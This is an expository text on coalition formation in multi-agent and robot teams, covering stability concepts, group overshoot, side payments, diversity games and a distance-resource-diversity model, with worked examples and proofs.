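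It often makes sense to keep adding robots even as the output per robot falls. In *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), one drone worked with up to ten ground robots. As the team grew, each ground robot spent a smaller share of its time heading for a goal, but the team visited more goals and reached them earlier.

### Three tests of stability

The best group size can differ from the size that lasts. In one example, five identical agents can form any groups they like, and the members of each group share its value equally. The payoffs are as follows.

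| Group size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff per member | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Total for the group | 5 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Added by the last member | 5 | 11 | 11 | 5 | −2 |

Every agent would most like to be in a group of three. An owner with only one job for the agents would send four, because adding the fifth lowers the total. If the agents can work in separate groups, the best division is three and two, with a total of 43.

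Whether a partition of agents into coalitions lasts depends on what the agents are allowed to do. A partition is Nash stable if no agent would gain by going alone or joining another coalition, whether or not that coalition would accept it. It is individually stable if no agent would gain by going alone or joining a coalition whose members would be no worse off for accepting it. It is core stable if no set of agents could form a new coalition that makes all of them better off.

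| Partition | Payoffs | Total | Nash stable | Individually stable | Core stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five together | 6 each | 30 | yes | yes | no |
| Four and one | 8 each, and 5 | 37 | no | yes | no |
| Three and two | 9 each, and 8 each | 43 | yes | yes | yes |

When all five agents are together, an agent that leaves alone gets 5 instead of 6, so no agent leaves alone. But if three left together, each would get 9, so the partition is not in the core.

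If the agents split into a group of four and one alone, the lone agent could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by joining the four. Each of the four would drop from 8 to 6, so they will refuse if they can. The partition is therefore stable only if groups can turn newcomers away. Even then, it fails the core test, because three of the four could leave the fourth behind and get 9 each.

If the five agents split into a trio and a pair, an agent that moves from the pair to the trio makes it a group of four and still gets 8. One that moves the other way makes a new trio and still gets 9. Nobody gains by going alone. The trio's members already have the highest possible payoff, so no new coalition can attract them, and the pair cannot do better by themselves. Every other division fails all three tests because it leaves two lone agents, or a pair and a lone agent, who would all gain by merging.

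Each rule about movement has a drawback in this example. Free entry can leave everyone in a group that is too big. Requiring permission to join protects the four but shuts out the fifth, who is worse off than in the group of five. If agents can move only one at a time, the five can be stuck on 6 each, even though all of them would gain from splitting into three and two, because the first to leave would have to accept 5 for a while.

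Core stability avoids this trap but requires more coordination, since three agents have to find each other, agree and leave together. Nash stability requires the least. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017) chose it in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System* because a robot that wants to move only has to announce its decision and needs nobody's permission. They designed their robots to prefer smaller groups. The same three tests apply when agents also care which types of agents they work with, but stable groups are then harder to find.

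If agents are identical and their payoffs depend only on group size, agents who move freely will eventually stop moving. We can give each group a score equal to the sum of the payoffs for every size up to its own, so a group of three scores 5 + 8 + 9 = 22. When an agent moves, the total score of all the groups changes by exactly that agent's gain. Since the total rises with every move an agent wants to make and cannot rise forever, the moves must end.

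The combined score, however, differs from the total payoff. It is 36 for five together and 35 for each of the other two partitions in the table, so the worst of the three scores highest. The good partition is also fragile. A member of the pair loses nothing by joining the trio, and if it does, its former partner is left with 5 and joins the group too, for 6. All five are then in one group, and none will leave.

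### Why free entry makes groups too large

Behavioural ecologists found the same problem in animals. A flock or herd may protect its members from predators and help them find food, but it may also make them compete for that food. Earlier work often assumed that animals would live in groups of the size that gave each member the highest fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and reproducing. Giraldeau and Caraco (1993) point out that this ignores whether groups of that size are stable.

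*Optimal group size is unstable*, a 1983 paper by the biologist R. M. Sibly, argues that animal groups tend to grow past their best size. If a solitary animal joins a group that is already at its best size, it will do slightly worse than the members did before, but much better than it would alone, so it joins. Others do the same, and the group stops growing only when joining is no better than staying solitary. By then the members have lost most or all of the advantage of living together.

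Katharine Anderson's *Group Formation with a Network Constraint* presents an economic model in which payoffs are single-peaked, meaning they rise with group size up to one best size and then fall. In her worked case, 100 agents each earn g(20 − g) in a group of g. An agent earns 19 alone, 36 in a pair, and 100, the maximum, in a group of ten. Ten groups of ten would be stable, because an agent that moved to another group would bring it to eleven members and earn 99.

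The agents do not form groups of ten, the best size, if they start out alone and move one at a time to whatever earns them the most at that moment. The first to move forms a pair. The next can earn 36 in a second pair or 51 as the third member of the first, so it joins the first. Later agents make the same comparison and keep joining that group until it has 17 members. An eighteenth member would earn 36, the same as in a new pair. A second group then starts and grows in the same way. The agents end up in two groups of 16, whose members earn 64 each, and four groups of 17, whose members earn 51 each. Their combined payoff is 5,516, which is 55% of the 10,000 they would get in groups of ten.

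Anderson proves that when payoffs are single-peaked and agents start alone, this process leads to the stable partition with the lowest total payoff, whatever order the agents move in. This happens because newcomers ignore the losses they cause others. When the seventeenth member joins, it earns 51 instead of the 36 it could get in a new pair, a gain of 15, while the 16 existing members each lose 13, a total of 208. Even agents that look ahead can reach the same outcome if they discount the future enough.

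No member of a group of 17 gains by leaving alone, because a solitary agent earns only 19, but ten agents who left together would nearly double their payoffs. Sibly's argument leads to an even worse outcome with these payoffs. It lets a solitary animal choose only between joining the group and staying alone, and a seventeenth or eighteenth member still gains by joining, so the group would grow to 18, with each member earning 36.

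### What happens when groups can refuse

The main reply to Sibly is that members need not let everyone in. Gerard et al., in *Herd size in large herbivores*, describe later versions of the model that let members repel joiners and account for effects on relatives. *The evolution of group size and kin structure in complex societies* criticizes past models more broadly for largely assuming free entry even when it would harm the members.

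Refusing an outsider takes effort, though, and it can fail. In the five-agent example, each of the four members loses 2 if the fifth gets in, so keeping it out is worth up to 2 to each of them. If guarding the group takes more effort than that, they do better to let it in. According to *Facing the crowd*, whether groups form and how large they become depends on who wins this conflict between insiders and outsiders. Male dunnocks, for example, often cannot stop other males from settling on their territories, even when they would do better without them.

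Relatives have a reason to stay out voluntarily. Biologists weight an animal's effect on a relative's reproduction by their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. When the fifth agent joins the four, it gains 1 and they lose 8 in total. If it is related to each of them by more than 1/8, their weighted loss exceeds its gain. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that gives its teammates' losses some weight. Even a small weight is enough here, because four agents lose and only one gains.

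A different reply is that there may be no single best size for groups to overshoot. *The Evolution of coloniality*, on birds that nest in colonies, objects that the instability argument assumes an optimal size and a particular relationship between fitness and group size. Field data suggest that heron colony size directly reflects the local food supply, so a large colony may simply be in a place with more food. Birds of different ages or abilities may also do best in colonies of different sizes. There is little comparable evidence for other species. It is easier to check whether a peak exists for robots, and experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it can disappear when the layout changes.

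A lack of contacts can limit entry to a group even when its members do not. Anderson studied agents who can join a group only if they already have a contact in it. In one example, 12 agents stand in a ring and know only their neighbours, and the best group size is two. If they move in order around the ring, they form two groups of six, as they would with no restriction. If agents far apart move first, several groups start separately, and the result can be four groups of three.

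Anderson then simulated 1,000 games on each kind of network, with a best group size of ten. The fewer contacts agents had, the more of the maximum payoff they achieved. Agents who cannot reach an overcrowded group have to start a new one. Networks of neighbours also did better than networks with many random links, because an agent whose contacts all know each other has access to fewer groups. Radio range may restrict robots in a similar way. If robots choose their own groups and share payoffs equally, connecting every robot to every team could make the groups worse.

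### Unequal shares and side payments

Everything so far assumes that members split the proceeds equally. Under an equal split, a group refuses any newcomer who lowers the average payoff, even one who adds more to the total than it could earn alone. Suppose an agent alone earned 3 instead of 5. A trio that shares equally would reject a fourth member, because each founder's payoff would drop from 9 to 8. If the trio could give the newcomer 4 out of the new total of 32, each founder would get 9.33 and all four would gain.

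But the newcomer is as capable as the founders, so it can offer two of them a new trio in which they get 9.4 each and it gets 8.2. Unequal shares among identical agents encourage such offers. In the earlier example of the fire service, the police and the volunteer club, an unequal split was stable because the fire service had the only vehicle.

Side payments, which agents make to each other on top of their shares, can free a stuck group. If one agent leaves a group of five, its payoff drops from 6 to 5, while the four who stay go up to 8 each. If each of the four pays the leaver 0.5, it gets 7 and they get 7.5, so everyone gains. One of the four can then join the lone agent without losing anything, and the remaining three have reason to encourage this because their payoffs rise to 9.

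However, payments between agents can also break up a partition that was stable without them. When five agents split into a trio and a pair, each member of the trio gets 9 and has no reason to leave. With payments, the pair can offer one member of the trio 9.5 to join them. The new trio makes 27, which leaves 8.75 for each of the original pair, so all three gain. The two agents left behind can then make the same sort of offer.

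No division of the proceeds prevents this. To rule out such offers, every possible trio would have to receive at least 27 in total. The five agents would then need an average of 9 each, or 45 altogether, but they can make at most 43. Six agents can form two trios and make 54, which gives everyone 9. Identical agents who can pay each other are thus core stable only if they can all be in groups with the highest payoff per member, because otherwise the agents left in the smaller group can always make others a better offer.

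Another approach is to charge newcomers for the harm they do, or equivalently to pay each member its marginal contribution, which is the group's total with that member minus the total without it. An agent's gain from moving then equals the change in the combined output of all agents. Each member of the group of five gets −2, so one leaves and earns 5 alone, which raises the total by 7, from 30 to 37. Each of the remaining four now gets 5, so one of them joins the lone agent to get 11, which raises the total by 6, to 43. These two moves take the agents from the worst of the three partitions to the best, and neither needs anyone's permission. In other cases, single moves may stop short of the best partition, but no move that an agent wants to make can lower the total.

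The rule pays out more than the agents produce. With groups of three and two, every agent's marginal contribution is 11, so the five are owed 55 but produce only 43. Robots with one owner can still follow the rule, because their payoffs are only numbers in a program. Separate agencies or firms would need someone to supply the other 12.

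## Which mixes of types form stable teams

When agents differ in type, a team's stability depends on its mix as well as its size. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) introduced a simple model of this, the hedonic diversity game, in which every agent belongs to one of two types and ranks teams only by the share of each type. For example, a drone ranks a team of three drones and one ground vehicle equally with a team of six drones and two ground vehicles, because both are three-quarters drones. The model ignores team size to isolate the effect of the mix.

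Agents of the same type can want different things. Bredereck and colleagues give the example of a conference dinner, where some junior researchers want to relax with their peers while others want to meet senior people.

### Everyone prefers their own type

If every agent wants its own type to make up as large a share of its team as possible, any partition into single-type teams is stable, including the one where every agent is alone. Each agent already has a share of 100%, so no move can improve on it.

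Much milder preferences can also separate the types. Suppose every agent would rather be alone than in a team where its own type isn't the majority. Two types can't both be the majority, so every mixed team has members who want to leave. If agents will accept exactly half, balanced teams are possible but fragile. In a team of three drones and three vehicles, if one drone breaks down, the other two make up only 40% of the team, so they leave.

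The economist Thomas Schelling found something similar in a 1969 model of neighbourhoods. People of two types stand in a line, and anyone with too few neighbours of their own type moves. Bredereck and colleagues recount that when Schelling tried this with dimes and pennies, it almost always ended in complete segregation. Later work found that segregation is less extreme when people want at least half of their neighbours to be like them, because the average size of a same-type cluster then doesn't depend on the size of the population. Neither result applies directly to teams, because teams don't overlap as neighbourhoods do.

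### Everyone prefers the other type

Suppose four drones scout for two carriers, ground vehicles that recharge them. The drones compete for charging and the carriers compete for scouts, so every agent wants its team to have the highest possible share of the other type. Game theorists call this the Bakers and Millers game, because a baker wants many millers to buy flour from and few rival bakers.

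| Partition | Share of the other type, for carriers | Share of the other type, for drones |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams of one carrier and two drones | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Two mixed pairs and two lone drones | 1/2 | 1/2 in a pair, 0 alone |

The partition with the pairs is not core stable, because one carrier can leave its partner and team up with the two lone drones. The carrier's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the drones' from 0 to 1/3, so all three gain.

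The two teams of three are core stable. Carriers would join a new team only if more than 2/3 of it were drones, and drones would join only if more than 1/3 of it were carriers. No mixed team can meet both conditions, because the two shares would add up to more than one. Neither type would join a team made up only of its own type, because the share of the other type would be zero.

*Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) generalises this argument to any number of types. It proves that if everyone wants their own type to make up as small a share of their team as possible, a partition is core stable whenever every team has the same proportions. With two medics added to the six machines, two teams of one carrier, two drones and one medic would be stable. One team of all eight would be stable too, because the condition doesn't restrict team size.

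Equal proportions are sufficient for core stability but not necessary. After the carrier leaves with the two lone drones, the partition consists of a team of three, a mixed pair and the drone that the carrier left behind. This partition is core stable, even though the lone drone would gain by joining the pair, because the pair's drone would be worse off. A stricter test, which lets a new team form if some members gain and none lose, rules this partition out. The second carrier could take the lone drone and a drone from the team of three, which would be no worse off. Only partitions with equal proportions pass the stricter test. With three carriers and four drones, the only such partition is a single team of seven.

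Some robots can't reach every site, as when rubble blocks some ground vehicles but drones can fly anywhere. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025) study this kind of restriction in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, where the agents at each location form a coalition and only one type can choose any location. They prove that a Nash stable outcome still exists and give a fast method for finding one.

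Stable outcomes can differ in quality, though. One example, recast here with robots, has two drones, four vehicles and two sites. Two vehicles can reach only the first site, one can reach only the second, and one can reach both. If each site has one drone and two vehicles, nobody gains by moving. The same is true if both drones and three vehicles are at the first site, but then the fourth vehicle has no drone. The best stable outcome always gives a drone to more than half as many vehicles as the best possible assignment does, but the worst stable outcome can give one to far fewer.

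### Preferences in between

A core stable partition always exists at both extremes, but there may be none when agents want intermediate mixes. Bredereck and colleagues show the latter with an example of nine agents, presented here as seven drones and two vehicles. The table ranks teams by the number of drones per vehicle.

| Agents | Favourite | Next choices, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Drones 1 to 4 and vehicle 1 | 6 | 5, 4, 3.5, 3, 7 |
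| Drone 5 | 5 | 4, 3.5, 3, 6, 7 |
| Drones 6 and 7 and vehicle 2 | 3 | 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Drones prefer all of these mixes to having no vehicle, but they would rather have no vehicle than share one with fewer than three drones. Vehicles prefer all of these mixes to having no drones. The preferences are single-peaked, as in Anderson's model, but the peak is a favourite mix instead of a best size.

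Suppose that a core stable partition exists. The proof shows step by step what it would have to look like, until nothing is left.

1. At least one team is mixed, because otherwise drones 1, 2 and 3 would team up with vehicle 1. Every mixed team has at least three drones per vehicle, or its drones would leave.
2. Some mixed team has at least five drones per vehicle. If none had more than four, drones 1 to 5 would form a team with vehicle 1, and all six would gain.
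3. That team has at least six members. A second mixed team would need at least four, which makes ten, and there are only nine agents. So there is only one mixed team.
4. Drone 5 is in that team, and the team has exactly five drones per vehicle. Otherwise drone 5 has six, seven or no vehicle at all, and would prefer three. It could get that by joining drones 6 and 7 and vehicle 2, who would all gain as well.
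5. Drones 1 to 4 are in the team too, because any of them left out could take drone 5's place in that breakaway team of three drones. The mixed team is therefore drones 1 to 5 with one vehicle.
6. Drones 6 and 7 then have no vehicle. They can join drones 1 to 4 and vehicle 1 in a team with six drones, and all seven gain. Only drone 5 loses. So this partition isn't stable either, and no other is left.

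If the agents acted on these offers, the teams would keep re-forming in a cycle. Drone 5, now left out, would recruit drones 6 and 7 and vehicle 2. Drones 1 to 4 and vehicle 1, now down to four drones per vehicle, would invite drone 5 back. Drones 6 and 7 would then be sharing a vehicle with fewer drones than they prefer and would leave it, restarting the cycle.

Bredereck and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a diversity game has a core stable partition is NP-complete. Checking a given partition is easy. For each possible number of drones and vehicles, a program counts the agents of each type that would prefer that mix to what they have, and checks whether there are enough to form the team. The hard part is finding a stable partition or showing that none exists. The proof uses an earlier hardness result for games in which agents care only about group size. If every mixed team has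 exactly one drone, the share of drones is 1/(*s* + 1), where *s* is the number of vehicles, so preferences about shares can stand in for preferences about size.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be easier. *Fractional Hedonic Games* studies a related class of games, in which agents rate a coalition by the average value they place on its members. Even checking whether a given partition is stable is hard in these games. The paper describes a program that repeatedly searches for a group that would break away and lets it do so. The program was reasonably efficient on real-world examples with up to 1,000 players.

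A core stable partition also always exists if one type has only one agent, such as one medic among several robots. The medic picks the mix they like best among those that all the members would accept, and the remaining robots work alone. A mixed group can't break away without the medic, who has no reason to leave.

### Moves by one agent at a time

A Nash stable partition may not exist even with only two agents. Suppose a vehicle wants to be alone and a drone wants to be with the vehicle. The vehicle leaves whenever they are together, and the drone joins it whenever they are apart. Boehmer and Elkind (2019) prove in *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete, although the problem is manageable when one type has only a few agents.

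If the vehicle can refuse the drone, its problem disappears and the result is individually stable. Bredereck and colleagues prove that an individually stable partition always exists when there are two types and preferences are single-peaked. Their method orders the agents by favourite mix and adds them to a team one by one. Each newcomer brings the mix closer to what the members want, so nobody objects. Once the mix first reaches a member's favourite, that member refuses anyone who would push it further.

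For example, suppose a vehicle wants a team that is 4/5 drones. Four drones have favourite shares of 4/5, 3/4, 3/4 and 2/3, and everyone prefers shares closer to their favourite. The first three drones join one at a time, bringing the share of drones to 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. The fourth would raise it to 4/5, so the two drones that want 3/4 reject it. The full method also has to stop members from leaving for teams that formed earlier, and it pairs up the agents that remain.

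Boehmer and Elkind found a simpler method that works for two types even when preferences are not single-peaked. An agent is willing if it likes a half-and-half team at least as much as a team of its own type. Suppose there are fewer willing drones than willing vehicles. The method puts all the willing drones into one team with an equal number of willing vehicles and leaves every other agent alone. Lone agents may then join the team one at a time, if they gain and no member loses. Members don't want to leave, because neither joining nor any later change made them worse off. The lone drones all prefer being alone to a half-and-half team, so they reject any vehicle that wants to pair up.

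A stable partition can still leave every agent worse off than another partition would. For example, if four vehicles and a drone all most prefer a team of five, but no vehicle is willing to start in a pair, this method leaves all five alone. The method for single-peaked preferences would put them together. In simulations with equal numbers of each type, up to 50, the single-peaked method also left agents better off on average under two of three ways of generating preferences, and about equally well off under the third.

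Boehmer and Elkind also simulated agents that moved whenever they gained and the new team accepted them, and these agents reached a stable partition every time. That outcome isn't guaranteed, however. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, 2022) gives an example with 26 agents in which four can keep moving between teams forever, even though preferences are single-peaked and a stable partition exists. A larger example can cycle even if everyone starts alone. Random simulations evidently seldom produce such cases, so the risk for a typical robot team is probably small, but a designer who needs a guarantee has to add a rule that prevents endless moves.

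### More than two types

With three types, even an individually stable division into teams may not exist. Boehmer and Elkind's example needs only one agent of each type, say a drone, a vehicle and a medic. Each prefers being in a pair to being alone, and being alone to being in a team of three. The drone prefers the vehicle to the medic as a partner, the vehicle prefers the medic to the drone, and the medic prefers the drone to the vehicle.

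If the drone and the vehicle are together, the vehicle leaves to join the medic. The medic then leaves to join the drone, and the drone leaves to join the vehicle, which restores the original pair. Allowing agents to refuse newcomers doesn't stop this cycle, because whoever is alone always accepts. With five or more types, deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete.

Simplifying the model so that agents care only about their own type's share of the team does not guarantee stability. If every agent is its own type, that share is one divided by the team's size, so the simplified model includes every game in which agents care only about group size. Brandt and colleagues found such a game with 15 agents and no individually stable partition. The smallest example known before that had 63 agents.

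Limiting team size helps more. In another paper titled *Hedonic Diversity Games*, Ganian, Hamm and colleagues (2022) prove that when the number of types and the maximum team size are both small, the time needed to find a Nash or individually stable partition, or show that none exists, grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But it grows extremely fast with the number of types and the maximum team size, so the method suits teams of three or four better than teams of ten.

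Types can also be positions on a scale, such as a robot's speed. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026), each agent has a number, and how well a team suits it depends on how much its number differs from the others', measured for instance by the average or largest difference. A convoy is roughly like this, because a fast robot loses time behind a slow one. These games always have stable partitions, though their quality varies widely.

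### When members value their team equally

The failures so far all involve agents that disagree about which team is better. Drone 5, for example, prefers to leave a team that suits drones 1 to 4 perfectly. Such disagreements can't arise if all members of any given team get the same payoff from it, a condition game theorists call the common ranking property. A core stable partition then always exists.

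The proof is a procedure that Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022) describe in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*. It lists all possible teams and forms the one with the highest payoff per member. It then removes that team's members, forms the best team from the remaining agents, and repeats until no agents are left.

Members of the first team already have the highest payoff that any team offers, so they have no reason to leave. The second team offers the highest payoff available among the remaining agents, so its members have no reason to leave either. The same argument applies to every later team. If two teams tie, the procedure forms the larger one, which makes the partition individually stable too. If an outsider could join a team without lowering its members' payoff, the enlarged team would have been at least as good, and the procedure would have formed it instead.

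The two carriers and four drones give a different result under this rule. Suppose, as in the rescue example but ignoring travel, that a carrier and a drone produce a benefit of 100, and a second drone raises it to 120. A third drone or a second carrier adds nothing, and a team without both types produces nothing. If members share the benefit equally, each gets 50 in a pair and 40 in a team of three. The procedure forms two pairs and leaves two drones idle, for a total of 200. Two teams of three would produce 240, but a carrier and a drone in either team would break away as a pair.

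Under the Bakers and Millers preferences, the pairs broke up and the teams of three lasted. The machines here are the same, and only the payoffs have changed. If drones could join a team without permission, each idle drone would join a different pair, raising its payoff from 0 to 40, and no machine would then gain by moving. The result would be the two teams of three and the higher total.

Equal payoffs within a team can also lead agents to sort by ability. Suppose there are two fast robots and two slow ones, and they work in pairs. Each member gets 10 in a fast pair, 7 in a mixed pair and 2 in a slow pair. The fast robots pair up and leave the slow ones together, so the total payoff is 24, while two mixed pairs would get 28.

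The loss can be much larger. Suppose ten agents get 10 each if they all work together, one of them gets 11 alone, and every other team gets nothing. That agent leaves, and the total falls from 100 to 11. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that with *n* agents, the best total is never more than *n* times that of a core stable partition. If it were larger, some agent in the best partition would get more than the entire stable total. Its teammates would get the same amount, so they would all leave the stable partition to form that team.

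Equal sharing still does not guarantee Nash stability. Suppose one agent gets 1 alone, another gets 3 alone, and they get 2 each together. The weaker agent gains by joining the stronger one, which then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable.

The procedure is fast only if the list of teams is short. Grouping agents into types shortens the list. For example, two carriers and four drones can form 63 teams, but these have only 14 compositions. Finding the partition with the highest total is much harder than finding a stable one, and is NP-hard even if no team can have more than three members.

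### Whose preferences these are

Equal valuation fits some real groups. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's main example is the general partnership, a business whose partners share profits and liabilities equally. They also mention students who share one grade for a class project. Rescue agencies or firms that agree in advance to split proceeds equally would also fit.

It fits poorly when some members use more resources than others, as when one drone flies further, or when some have more bargaining power, as when the fire service has the only vehicle.

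When all the robots have one owner, the designer can impose equal valuation, which guarantees a stable result. A model of team formation that combines distance, resources and diversity also assumes equal valuation. The designer still has to choose the right payoff. Giving each member the average payoff leaves two drones idle in the carrier example. If each member instead receives the team's whole benefit, one team can take too many robots. For example, if a third and a fourth drone each added 1 to a team's benefit, the first team would take all four drones and produce 122, and the other carrier would have none.

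Preferences about the mix itself are most plausible for people and organisations. Bredereck and colleagues give language learning, shared housing and schools as examples. An agency responding to a disaster might also want most of a team to be its own staff, so that everyone follows the same procedures. Robots have no such preferences, but their owners may have interests that work the same way. If one company owns the carriers and others own the drones, every extra drone in a team lengthens the wait for charging, which disadvantages each drone's owner.

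## A model that combines distance, resources and diversity

The games in the last section leave out the agents' locations, and the earlier examples of group size leave out differences between agents. Wang, Han and Jue-Rajasingh (2025), in *Group Formation through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling*, combine distance, resources and agent type in one model. They built it for cross-sector partnerships, in which public bodies, companies and nonprofits work together. A company might bring money and technical skill, for example, and a government its legal powers. They suggest it could also apply to human–robot teams, joint disaster response and collaborative sensing.

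All members of a group get the same payoff, as in the equal-valuation games of the last section, so stable groups always exist. The formula determines how large and how mixed those groups are.

### The formula

Each agent has a fixed location, a type, and an amount of resource that belongs to its type. "Resource" is meant broadly and can include skills or other capabilities. If a group's members have a total of *a* units of public resource, *b* of private and *c* of nonprofit, the group's resource is

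R = a + b + c + ab + ac + bc

The first three terms are the plain total. The products are a bonus for diversity, one for each pair of types.

Wang and colleagues check the formula on three partnerships, each with 6 units in total. The partnership with (6, 0, 0) gets no bonus and scores 6, while (4, 2, 0) scores 6 + 8 = 14 and (2, 2, 2) scores 6 + 12 = 18. The bonus depends on how evenly the units are divided among the types as well as on the number of types. A partnership with (5, 0.5, 0.5) has all three types but scores 11.25, less than the one with (4, 2, 0).

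A newcomer adds its own resource multiplied by the sum of one and the group's resources of other types. A company with 2 units therefore adds 2 to a group of companies, but 10 to a group with 4 units of public resource.

The cost of a group is D, the sum of the distances between every two members. A group of three has three such distances and a group of six has 15, so D grows quickly with size even if everyone is close together. The payoff must rise with R and fall with D, and the example Wang and colleagues give is

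payoff of each member = R / e^D

With this function, each extra unit of distance cuts the payoff by 63%.

Every member gets the whole of R/e^D, not a share of it. This makes sense for benefits like reputation or protection, which one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others, but not for money. In *Partnerships*, Farrell and Scotchmer (1988) studied groups that divide their output equally. They found that a stable partition exists there too, but that partnerships are inefficiently small when people differ in ability.

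### Three agents of three types

Suppose a drone, a ground vehicle and a medic each have 2 units of their own type of resource, and each is a distance *d* from the other two. An agent alone gets 2. Two together get 8e^(−d) each, and all three together get 18e^(−3d) each, where 3d is the sum of the distances between the three pairs.

| Distance d | Payoff in a pair | Payoff in the trio | Result if all start alone |
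|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.93 | 7.32 | all three team up |
| 0.5 | 4.85 | 4.02 | a pair, which refuses the third |
| 0.7 | 3.97 | 2.20 | a pair, which refuses the third |
| 1.0 | 2.94 | 0.90 | a pair, which the third does not want to join |
| 1.5 | 1.79 | 0.20 | everyone stays alone |

Each agent gets more in a trio than in a pair up to a distance of 0.405, which is half the natural logarithm of 18/8. The third agent wants to join up to a distance of 0.732, because until then it gets more in the trio than the 2 it gets alone. Agents do better in a pair than alone up to a distance of 1.386.

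At distances between 0.405 and 0.732, the third agent wants to join the pair, but the pair refuses. The refusal lowers the three agents' total payoff up to a distance of about 0.51 and raises it beyond that. At 0.5, for example, the total is 12.05 if they form a trio and 11.70 if the third agent stays alone.

At 0.5, if agents could pay each other, the third agent could compensate the other two for letting it join, because joining raises its payoff by 2.02 and lowers their combined payoff by 1.67. But any two of the three can make 9.70 as a pair, so the trio would need a total of 14.56 to prevent all rival offers, and it makes only 12.05. The bidding would continue, as it did among the five identical agents.

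The assumption that each member gets the full group payoff has a large effect. If members divided it equally, all three distances would halve, to 0.203, 0.366 and 0.693. Two drones would also never team up, because half of their combined resource of 4 is only the 2 that each has alone. When each gets the full payoff, two drones team up if they are within 0.693 of each other.

### Why a stable partition always exists

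Wang and colleagues prove that an individually stable partition always exists, meaning one in which no agent would gain by going off alone or by joining another group that would accept it. The proof comes from an earlier model with only one type of agent, in *Structural Stability of a Family of Group Formation Games* (Wang, Moharrami and colleagues, 2021).

To see why the moves must end, we can list every agent's payoff from highest to lowest and rank two such lists by the first entry where they differ. An agent moves only if it gains and the group it joins doesn't lose. The enlarged group's payoff is therefore higher than the mover's old payoff and at least as high as its new teammates' old payoff. Only the agents left behind can lose, and their old payoff was the same as the mover's, so it was lower than the enlarged group's new payoff. Each move thus produces a higher-ranked list, so no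 partition can recur. Since there are finitely many partitions, the process stops after a finite number of moves.

At a distance of 0.5, the trio's list is (4.02, 4.02, 4.02). If two members leave together, the list becomes (4.85, 4.85, 2), which ranks higher in this ordering, but the total falls from 12.05 to 11.70.

The 2021 proof shows that each move makes the list strictly higher, which rules out an endless cycle. In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues say only that the list never goes down, which would not rule out a cycle among partitions with equal lists.

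This argument doesn't use the formula. It requires that members have equal payoffs and that groups can refuse newcomers, and it would work just as well if diversity were harmful or distance helpful. The theorem is therefore not evidence for the model's account of distance and diversity. It also stops applying if each robot's travel is deducted from its own payoff, because a drone from across town would then get less than its teammates. The theorem still applies if an agent's individual deduction is the same whichever group it joins.

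The 2021 paper also proves that a stronger kind of equilibrium exists, in which no subset of a group gains by moving together, either to a new group or to an existing one that accepts them. If the three agents at a distance of 0.5 are already a trio, none leaves alone, because it would get 2 instead of 4.02. The trio is therefore individually stable, but it is not an equilibrium of the stronger kind, because two members can leave together and get 4.85 each. If the agents move one at a time, they end up as a pair and a lone agent when they start alone, but stay a trio when they start together.

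Even under the stronger equilibrium, a good group can fail to form, because only agents who are already in the same group can move together. In an example from the 2021 paper, three agents stand on a line at 0, 0.6 and 1.2, with resources of 2, 1 and 2. A group's payoff is its total resource divided by one plus the greatest distance between members.

- Alone, they get 2, 1 and 2.
- Either end agent with the middle one gets 3/1.6 = 1.88, so the end agent refuses.
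- The two end agents together get 4/2.2 = 1.82, so neither wants to pair up.
- All three together get 5/2.2 = 2.27 each.

All three agents would be better off as a trio, but there is no first step towards it, and staying alone counts as a strong equilibrium. This arrangement is not core stable, because under core stability agents from different groups can leave together. The procedure from the last section, which forms the group with the highest payoff first, would form the trio immediately.

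Caskurlu and Kizilkaya used the same ordering of lists to prove a stronger result, that the partition with the highest possible list is both core stable and individually stable, and that no other partition makes anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Finding such a partition is NP-hard in general, even with groups of at most three.

### How the measure of distance changes the groups

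In the 2021 model, a group's spread depends only on its territory, the region inside the outline of its members' locations. The spread could be the greatest distance between two members, the territory's area or the length of its border. With any of these measures, an agent already inside the territory can join without adding to the cost. The newer model uses a sum of distances, so every new member adds to the cost wherever it stands.

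The pair rejects the third agent because D is the sum of the distances between members. If D were the greatest distance instead, a trio with every two members d apart would get 18e^(−d) and a pair 8e^(−d), so the pair would always accept the third agent. Three agents starting alone would then team up at distances up to 1.386, the limit for a pair. Between 1.386 and 2.197, the trio would still be better than being alone, but no two agents would gain by pairing up first.

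The difference between the sum of distances and the greatest distance is clearest when one agent stands between two others. Suppose the drone and the medic are 1 apart, with the vehicle exactly halfway. As a pair, the drone and the medic get 2.94 each. Adding the vehicle raises the sum of distances from 1 to 2 and lowers their payoffs to 2.44 each, so they refuse it. If the model used the greatest distance instead, which stays at 1, they would get 6.62 each by letting the vehicle in. The greatest distance is often the natural choice for robots that need to stay in radio contact, and a robot in the middle could help by relaying messages.

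The 2021 paper's main results are about territories, and they depend on an agent already inside a group's territory being able to join without stretching it. In a stable partition, two groups can't each have a member in the other's territory. If they did, the member from the weaker group could join the stronger group, and both that member and the stronger group would gain. A strong group can be inside a weak group's territory, though, because the weak group's members would stretch the strong group's territory if they joined.

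This lets a researcher infer from a map which of two groups is stronger. The research summary *Modeling the formation of groups using Game Theory* describes how a 2024 journal version of the 2021 paper applied the model to well-established criminal gangs in Los Angeles. In a more general version of the model, groups can overlap in any way. The territory results don't carry over to the 2025 model, where a stronger group may refuse someone located among its members.

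Neither model includes a task. The agents never move, and D measures how far apart the members are for as long as the group lasts. That is reasonable for two agencies with offices in different cities, but robots usually travel once and then work side by side. Karam and colleagues treat distance this way in their firefighting model, which penalizes a robot's transfer based on the distance from its present team to the one it joins.

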